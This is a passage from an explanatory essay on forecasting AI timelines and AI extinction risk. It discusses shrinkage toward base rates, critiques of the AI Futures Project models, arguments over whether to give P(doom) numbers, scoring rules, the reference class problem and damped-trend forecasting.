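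Yudkowsky was right that the timeline was too long, but he also advised discarding the whole calculation, partly because he expected new methods to overtake it. Astral Codex Ten found instead that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, and that correcting one or two inputs fixed most of the forecast. This supports paying attention to detailed evidence more than it supports discarding the model.

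### What the experiments actually support

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, had once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally, but in 2021 he recommended that they stop using the term. The research supporting the outside view was about reference classes in the strict sense, with a record of similar cases and their outcomes. But people had also begun to say "outside view" when they extrapolated a trend, averaged several methods, deferred to experts, or distrusted an idea because it sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He had heard Cotra's model called both an outside view and an inside view.

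Kokotajlo thought that all these methods were sometimes useful, but he worried that people were using the evidence for one of them to make the others seem credible. For example, someone might suspect that people who expect AI soon are more likely to join the field, and so move their own forecast a few years later. That may be sensible, but the size of the adjustment is based on intuition, and the person may not have looked for biases in the other direction. Some readers replied that speakers usually make their method clear, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough.

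Several arguments for shrinking AI forecasts don't rest on data from past cases. Sempere would correct for suspected social pressure in the Bay Area, but no dataset supports that correction. MacAskill has no record of past civilizations to count, so he treats all centuries alike and gives each a 1 in n prior of being the most influential. The shopping experiments don't support either argument, so each needs its own defense. The selection effect is better supported, because it follows mathematically when errors are independent and of a known size, and so needs no reference class.

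### Applying the same prior twice

Suppose a reference class gives an average arrival date of 2060. A forecaster has evidence that by itself suggests 2028, correctly gives it a weight of 0.5, and publishes the result, 2044. A reader mistakes this for a raw forecast, moves it halfway to 2060, and gets 2052. This reduces the weight on the evidence to 0.25, which would be right if the variance of the evidence's error were three times as large as the forecaster thought, but the reader has no reason to believe this.

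The mistake can be worse with probabilities. Suppose the base rate of a catastrophe is 1% and the evidence is 20 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule turns odds of 1 to 99 into 20 to 99, or about 17%. A reader who mistakes those final odds for the strength of the evidence alone and combines them with the base rate again gets 0.2%, which is below the base rate even though all the evidence favored the catastrophe.

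To avoid this, a reader has to find out whether a published figure already contains the prior. This is easiest when the forecaster shows each step. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published both its model's output and an "all things considered" forecast, but titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) notes that the project gave no details of how it got from one to the other. Adjustments can also be hidden in the inputs. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo estimated that one measure of AI's usefulness was doubling every five months. Employee surveys had suggested about three and a half months, but he chose a slower rate partly out of deference to two other researchers.

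Whether shrinking a forecast repeats an earlier correction also depends on which correction the forecaster made. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he had moved his dates somewhat later because events tended to run slower than he guessed, but that he had not moved them toward 2050. Moving his forecast later again for general overoptimism would repeat that correction, but we could still ask whether he should have given 2050 some weight.

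If the forecaster has explained nothing, a reader can ask what the forecaster would have believed before seeing any evidence about AI, and how far the evidence moved them. A track record allows a more direct test. The reader can plot how far outcomes were from the class average against how far the forecasts were from it, and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means the forecasts need no more shrinkage, a slope of 0.5 means the reader should keep half of each forecast's distance from the average, and a slope above 1 means the forecaster has already shrunk too much. Nobody can run this test on AGI dates, but a reader can run it on the same person's forecasts of test scores or company revenue and apply the result to AGI dates, assuming the forecaster's habits carry over.

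Even a forecast that started from the right prior may need some correction. If a reader knows that nine equally well-informed people gave later dates, that is additional information, and using it wouldn't count anything twice.

### When detailed evidence should win

If a builder has finished everything except the painting, the average duration of past extensions hardly matters. In the formula w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the error σ is now very small, so w is close to 1.

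The forecast's weight, w, can also be high because the reference class is uninformative. Suppose a forecast of 2028 has an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the class average is again 2060. If arrival dates in the class also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the shrunk forecast is 2044. If they have a standard deviation of 40 years, w is 0.94 and the shrunk forecast is 2030. The formula therefore accounts for Yudkowsky's complaint about dissimilar cases, since a class that mixes very different technologies should barely move a reasonably precise forecast. However, it is hard to establish how precise AI forecasts are.

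The AI Futures Project's model is a good test because the group has published its workings in detail. The model projects the growth of effective compute, including the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and estimates when there will be enough for an Automated Coder, the group's milestone for automated coding. It is hard to determine how much is enough. The group originally used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

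In August 2026 they added two other methods. One uses AI revenue, and the other, their favorite, uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Each author then decided how much weight to give the three methods. The authors also published a simplified version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

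months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the Automated Coder stage, with a doubling time of five months. These inputs give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows what the formula gives when one input changes.

| Input changed | Source of the alternative value | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
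| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | Trend in those surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | Median in the full model | September 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | Bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |

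Kokotajlo had to use judgment because both sources are probably biased. METR thought its study understated AI's benefit because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overstate the benefit, although a constant exaggeration would barely affect the estimated growth rate.

The dates in the table differ by less than three years, which is small compared with the gap between 2028 and 2050. But every row assumes that exponential growth continues, and if growth slows, all the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from time horizons and revenue, but all three methods feed into the same larger model.

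### The dispute over the 2025 model

The AI Futures Project published an earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineers at the leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods started from a 15-minute time horizon (at an 80% success rate) and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The project gave a roughly 40% probability to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

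titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon and the target make no difference to that limit. One could start at a nanosecond and require a trillion years, and the curve would still get there in under four years. Another critic changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035. Even so, the authors had treated the 10% as exact.

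titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well, so the data didn't show which was right. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. There was also a problem with the forecasters' second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulations used dates they had chosen themselves. Eli Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed those choices.

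The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepted some of this. The project had paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug in its calculation of AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing that bug alone delayed the median by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the project's own, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

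They agreed that many curves fit the data, but they defended the accelerating one and said they should have given it more weight. METR measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. Their second argument was that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so each further doubling of the time horizon should be easier. titotal had doubted an earlier version of this argument, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

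The argument from infinity shows that if such an AI ever arrives, growth in the time horizon must outpace an exponential at some point. But it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had listed the disagreement over this curve as a major weakness of the time-horizon method. They preferred coding uplift, partly because acceleration matters less to that method. They also estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

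The 27-month correction gives a rough idea of how noisy such a model can be. An error of two or three years matters a great deal to someone choosing between 2027 and 2030, but it would justify only slight shrinkage toward a class whose arrival dates are spread over decades. If σ were 3 years and τ were 20, w would be 0.98. But correcting mistakes within a model doesn't show how likely the whole approach is to be wrong, and σ has to include that possibility. The high weight therefore depends on the assumption that the trends continue.

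titotal didn't propose a better model. Any precise yearly forecast, titotal thought, would encourage overconfidence, and people should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the technical critique but thought titotal was much too confident in this broader conclusion. The AI Futures Project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. A person who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away.

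## The case for giving no number: events without a reference class

A publisher or a builder can find a credible raw estimate and a base rate, but some people think that nobody can find either for human extinction caused by AI, and that a shrunk estimate would therefore be as arbitrary as the raw one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They objected only to using such forecasts in public policy. They accepted them as an academic exercise and thought the forecasts might help companies make private decisions.

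A government that restricts people's freedom owes the public a justification that reasonable people could accept. If it wanted to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, people who benefit from open models could fairly ask where the risk estimate behind the restriction came from. Narayanan and Kapoor compared such an estimate to a bare announcement that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, which nobody should act on without seeing the evidence.

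### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by induction, which means counting how past cases turned out. A car insurer does this with the accident records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough to set prices. Political events are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought extinction from AI was harder still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but in their view none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They called the difference between these kinds of events a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class.

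Deduction, or calculating from a trusted model of how something works, can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

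AI has no comparable law connecting small accidents to large ones. Harford is a little more hopeful, because people can observe smaller losses of life or money from AI, which may provide some evidence about the larger risks. That evidence would be useful only if small and large disasters had similar causes, and losing control of a superintelligent system might have little in common with today's accidents. Models such as Bio Anchors don't solve this problem either, because even a perfect estimate of the computing power AGI needs would not show whether people would keep control of it.

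That leaves subjective judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the estimates mainly reflected what participants already believed before the tournament.

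Some people who give numbers have similar doubts. In an interview that Harford quotes, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Why scores miss exaggerated risks

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust through a good record. People usually measure that record with a score that penalizes each forecast according to what happened. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With these definitions, lower scores are better.

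| Forecast | Outcome | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happens | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 80% | Doesn't happen | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% | Doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | Doesn't happen | 0.000001 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | Happens | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | Happens | 13.8 | Almost 1 |

The logarithmic and Brier scores both give a forecaster the best expected result for reporting the true probability, but they barely penalize exaggerating a tiny one. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving 1% to events that have a one-in-a-million chance. Under the logarithmic score, about 160 of these forecasts carry the same total penalty as one 80% forecast for an event that doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, it takes 6,400.

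Narayanan and Kapoor turned this into a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but by their estimate an observer would need around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better.

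These figures depend on G's floor, ε = 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε. Averaged over all forecasts, F's advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score, and ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score. Individual scores vary far more than this by luck, and Narayanan and Kapoor put their variance at about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be well below F's advantage for that advantage to be detectable. The required N grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹² as order-of-magnitude estimates. A fuller calculation gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

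But the numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. F and G would give identical answers to about 99% of those questions, so those wouldn't help compare them. An observer who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need roughly 1,000 questions.

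Catching a gross exaggeration is easier still. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Narayanan and Kapoor called systematic exaggeration of such risks "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong for a forecaster willing to answer hundreds of questions about rare events. The claim fits AI extinction better, because nobody has hundreds of independent and comparable questions to ask, and nobody would be alive to score the forecast if extinction happened. The objection from scoring therefore depends heavily on the objection about reference classes. Without a suitable class, we can't tell whether a forecaster's skill at elections, or even at rare accidents, carries over to AI extinction.

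Narayanan and Kapoor also worried that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean upward. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the forecast with the best expected score is the mean, about 3.4%. That is the probability that follows from those beliefs, so the score isn't really distorting the forecast. But a person can still report a fairly high number while thinking that the risk is probably tiny.

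Another method, reciprocal scoring, avoids the long wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of AI extinction are now public, and a forecaster who wants to match the others could start from those. Later forecasts might then agree more closely without being more accurate.

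### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long known that one event can have many base rates. The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but an English person with tuberculosis would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one they used.

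The homeowner from earlier has the same problem. Suppose the builder is about to start an extension in winter, and the homeowner wants to know the chance it will be finished within 10 months. The figures below are invented.

| Reference class | Finished within 10 months | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All extensions in the country | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% |
| All extensions begun in winter | 100 of 2,500 | 4% |
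| All extensions by this builder | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| This builder's extensions begun in winter | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The last class is the narrowest, but four jobs aren't enough. For one success in four trials, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from under 1% to about 81%. If the homeowner rejects that class, the rule gives no way to choose between the builder's record and the record of winter jobs, because neither class contains the other. The homeowner still has to choose between 30% and 4%, or find some way to combine them.

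For superhuman AI, the narrowest reference class has no past members. Under Reichenbach's rule, a forecaster would widen the class until it held enough cases, but by then it might include inventions or species that have little in common with AI.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects the other main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. On the classical interpretation, for example, one divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, but the answer depends on how one divides them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an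 eighth of a cubic foot, so the chance is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

People who define probability as a degree of belief can avoid the reference class problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with one another. Hájek objected that such a theory gives no reason to let probabilities guide one's actions. If the theory also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, one has to decide which evidence counts, and the problem returns. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, made the same reply to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients.

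Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears if every probability is relative to some condition. The builder's 30% and the winter jobs' 4% are then correct answers to different questions. But he conceded that we still have to decide which probability to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single case. These methods can therefore help an insurer but not someone forecasting the first superintelligent AI.

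If every probability has the reference class problem, the problem alone can't justify refusing to give a number for AI, because car insurers face it too and we still accept their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that the problem is more severe for AI extinction, with plausible classes so few, so dissimilar or so remote that the choice between them determines the answer.

### Probabilities for one-off events

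The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, thinks that events that look unique usually belong to some useful reference class. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he considers whether Greece might leave the euro. No country had done so as of 2015, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, states that withdrew from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. He defends a similar approach to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

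These classes would probably have different base rates, so Tetlock's approach doesn't remove Venn's problem. But forecasters who reason this way have done well on geopolitical questions, so the problem doesn't make forecasting impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that record but replied that extinction from AI is far more unusual than Greece leaving the euro, and that no training in forecasting helps when there is little evidence.

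Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He first argued that a percentage is a clearer version of a verbal opinion, which everyone agrees experts may give. If a team of experts studied whether people could reach Mars by 2050 and called it "unlikely", a space agency wouldn't know whether they meant 5% or 25%, and it might make different plans for each.

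Alexander also denied that a probability has to show how much its author knows. Someone would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to one they suspect is biased, if they have no idea which way. They know much more about the first coin, but anyone who wants to find out how much they know can ask. He compared this to answering "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does. Many excellent studies support the first answer, while the second is only a reasonable guess, but "no" is the right word for both.

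Alexander's third argument was that such numbers are useful in practice. The forecasting group Samotsvety might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. About 17% of the things they give that probability happen, and an oil trader would do better with their number than with a random one. Alexander suggested that anyone who objects to calling it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He gave a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

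The first two arguments apply equally to AI, but the third is weaker for it. We know that the 17% is useful because many similar forecasts have come true or failed, while nobody has checked the 20% in that way. Alexander agreed that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thought a probability was the best way to express a loosely held opinion.

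He added that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People find this absurd because they do know something, such as that earlier technologies haven't destroyed the world. But even as a starting point, 50% is questionable because, as with van Fraassen's cubes, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Splitting the probability equally between destruction and survival gives 50%, while splitting it equally among destruction by AI, destruction by something else, and survival gives AI a third. No real forecaster starts from complete ignorance, so this problem has little effect on actual forecasts.

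Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed with Alexander's general defense. They did not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and thought that better evidence could one day justify a number for AI, although they didn't expect it soon. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, disagreed with them about policy. The product manager argued that probabilities let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well, and can complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions.

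### Reporting ignorance separately

A single percentage combines what the forecaster knows with a guess about everything else. Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed separating the two in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. That person might give a 1/3 probability of rolling a star, because a third of the visible sides have one. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, and up to four could have one.

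Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 *Plausibility*, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. For an AI catastrophe, an expert could give three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

Two experts who both give a 25% probability might mean very different things. One might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, while the other has C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which also gives 25% if the ignorance is divided in the same 1-to-3 ratio as the evidence. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, so the plausibility of a catastrophe (C + I) is 99.7%.

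Lohn's method for discounting an unreliable expert resembles shrinkage, but it doesn't need a base rate. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that it won't happen, and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance, which gives a Belief of 6% and a Plausibility of 76%. Ordinary shrinkage, with a weight of 0.3 and an assumed base rate of 1%, would give 6.7%. The single number looks far more informative only because it assumes a base rate, and the base rate is what is in dispute.

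Giving the range is more honest, although it may not help much with a decision. The 30% reliability is also a guess, because nobody has measured how reliable experts are about AI catastrophes. The most useful part of Lohn's proposal may be the simple advice that policymakers who hear a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Alexander presumably wouldn't object, since he thinks people who care about the evidence behind a number should ask about it.

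### Deciding without a number

A small difference in the estimated chance of extinction can make a very large difference in a cost-benefit analysis. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that governments would take drastic steps, such as stopping AI development, based on a figure that nobody could justify. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

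Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk is high.

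This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as a low one. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. On expected costs alone, this is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. A government that refuses because of the cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that those who want to restrict people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it provides no evidence that AI is safe.

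People who refuse to give a number think nobody knows how much weight (w) a raw estimate deserves, so w could be almost anything between 0 and 1. With a raw estimate of 20% and a base rate of 1%, the shrunk estimate could be anywhere between the two. If a policy is worthwhile at both 1% and 20%, policymakers don't need a more precise estimate. If it is worthwhile only above 10%, they have to judge whether the risk is that high, even if they don't write down a number.

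Narayanan and Kapoor again argued without probabilities in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They wrote that they had not tried to quantify any, but they described their picture of the future as the median outcome, which is a rough claim about likelihood. They wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right and to rely on resilience against catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objected to treating "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

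By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing advanced AI as transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and they expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They thought the speed of human and organizational change would limit AI's effects on society more than the technology itself would. They still considered resilience the most neglected defense, and counted alignment as one of a broad set of protections. They summarized their worldview in four theses and gave no probability for any of them.

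They also took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and planned to test it regularly with long, open-ended tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. This fits the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew in 2024 between forecasts of extinction and forecasts of milestones. They supported forecasting milestones, since these happen often enough for forecasters to build a record, but warned that the definitions can be too easy to meet. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

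## Whether damped trends beat raw trends in statistical forecasting

Researchers have compared raw and damped trends using thousands of forecasts of sales, prices and populations, which, unlike forecasts of AGI or extinction, can already be scored. *Damping* is a form of shrinkage in which the forecaster assumes that growth will fade as the horizon lengthens instead of continuing at its current pace. Damping has usually made forecasts somewhat more accurate, but the benefit depends heavily on how steady the trend has been.

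### How a damped trend works

In the 1980s Everette Gardner ran forecasting projects for the US Navy's inventory system. He worried that the Navy was overestimating demand for spare parts, which usually leads to excess stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, adapted a standard technique called Holt's method, in which a forecaster keeps a running estimate of a series' current level and trend and extends the trend in a straight line. They added a damping parameter, φ (phi):

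forecast m steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × trend

Suppose a shop sells 100 coats a month and its sales are rising by 10 a month. A straight line forecasts monthly sales of 200 coats after ten months. A damped trend with φ = 0.9 adds 9 coats in the first month, 8.1 in the second, and so on, which gives about 159. The table shows how much the forecast depends on φ.

| φ | Forecast 1 month ahead | Forecast 10 months ahead | Ceiling on the forecast | Average time before the trend changes |
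|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 105 | 110 | 110 | 1 month |
| 0.9 | 109 | 159 | 190 | 9 months |
| 0.95 | 109.5 | 176 | 290 | 19 months |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | No ceiling | Never changes |

With φ = 0.9, the forecaster keeps 90% of the predicted rise one month ahead but 59% ten months ahead. Damping therefore shrinks the forecast toward no change, and the weight w on the trend falls as the horizon lengthens.

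Forecasters can estimate φ from past data. Gardner and McKenzie chose the value that would have given the best one-step-ahead forecasts of those data. If the trend has been strong and steady, this value is close to 1 and the forecast is almost a straight line. If the data are noisy or the trend keeps changing, φ is lower.

The last column of the table comes from Gardner's (2015) *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*. Suppose a trend continues at a constant pace until something breaks it, then restarts with a new slope, possibly zero. If φ is the chance that the trend survives each period, it lasts another φ/(1 − φ) periods on average. At φ = 0.5 the average is one period, and Gardner thought it would be foolish to extrapolate any trend at that value.

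This reading also explains the formula, because the trend adds its 10 coats in the first month with probability φ, in the second with probability φ², and so on. If the new slopes average zero, the damped forecast is the average over all the dates when the trend might break. A forecaster can therefore publish a damped curve without believing that growth will fade gradually. With φ = 0.9, the trend still has a 35% chance of lasting all ten months and taking sales to 200.

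For exponential growth, such as that of AI time horizons, a forecaster would damp the growth rate, so small differences in φ have large effects on the forecast. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years without damping, about 700-fold with φ = 0.99, and only 58-fold with φ = 0.9. A short record is hardly enough to distinguish these values of φ. A trend has a 92% chance of lasting eight years unbroken if φ is 0.99 and a 43% chance if φ is 0.9, so eight steady years are only about twice as likely in the first case.

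### The test on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 series from the first of the *M-competitions*, contests between forecasting methods organized by Spyros Makridakis. The series included company and industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. Gardner and McKenzie held back the last 6 values of each of the 181 yearly series, the last 8 of each of the 203 quarterly series and the last 18 of each of the 617 monthly series. They fitted the damped and undamped methods to the earlier values and compared the forecasts with the values held back.

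| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, undamped | Median error, damped | Median error, undamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Overall | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping reduced the overall mean error by about 10% and the median by about 5%, although the undamped method had a slightly lower median error at four and six steps ahead. The means are about twice the medians because forecasts for some series had very large errors, so damping seems to have helped largely by reducing the worst errors. That is useful, but the two methods performed similarly on a typical series.

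The forecast horizons were also shorter than they look in the table. Only the monthly series had 18 values held back, so the last rows cover forecasts of a year to a year and a half. The longest forecasts, for the yearly series, went six years ahead. That is long enough to be relevant to someone predicting AGI in 2028, but not to someone choosing between 2050 and 2116.

Scoring by percentage error also tends to favor low forecasts. A forecast of ten times the true value has an error of 900%, while a forecast of a tenth of the true value has an error of only 90%. Damping a rising trend lowers the forecast, so part of damping's advantage may come from the scoring.

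In the original competition, the undamped method had a mean error of 22.9%. Gardner and McKenzie cut this to 18.1% just by estimating the starting level and trend differently. Damping then cut it to 16.2%, a smaller improvement. If a forecaster has estimated a trend badly, estimating it better may help more than discounting it.

The raw forecasts in this test were straight lines. Gardner and McKenzie didn't allow φ to exceed 1, because the trend would then be exponential, which they thought was probably dangerous in an automatic system. The test therefore doesn't directly compare damped and undamped exponential growth.

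Damped trends can also beat forecasts that ignore the trend. Gardner later simulated a Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items, using nine years of real demand. His 2006 review, *Exponential smoothing*, reports that the damped trend reduced the average delay in filling backorders by 19%, or six days, compared with the Navy's existing method, which ignored trends. Managers chose to keep the delay as it was and hold 7% less stock, which saved $30 million. The damped trend gave the Navy the best forecasts, while straight-line trends consistently overestimated demand.

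### Strong trends need little damping

Gardner and McKenzie also looked at a subset of 111 series on which the competition had tested more sophisticated methods. Most of the 20 yearly series had a strong trend. The fitted φ was below 1 in only about 20% of them, and the damped and undamped methods were about equally accurate. Trends in the quarterly and monthly series were far more erratic, φ was below 1 more than 70% of the time, and damping improved accuracy.

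A rival system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped the trend in every series, and more heavily when the data were noisy. It generally had the lowest median error in the competition, but its mean error was poor because some of its forecasts were extremely far off. When a series really had a strong trend, the system's long-range forecasts were far too low. The estimate for the outlier in the James–Stein simulation was also shrunk too far.

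The 20% figure describes only about four series out of 20, so it doesn't show that yearly trends are usually safe to extend. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition and found that some damping was necessary in 84% of all the series and 71% of the 645 yearly ones. When they estimated the starting trend from the whole series instead of its first five values, these figures fell to 70% and 57%, so most yearly series still needed some damping.

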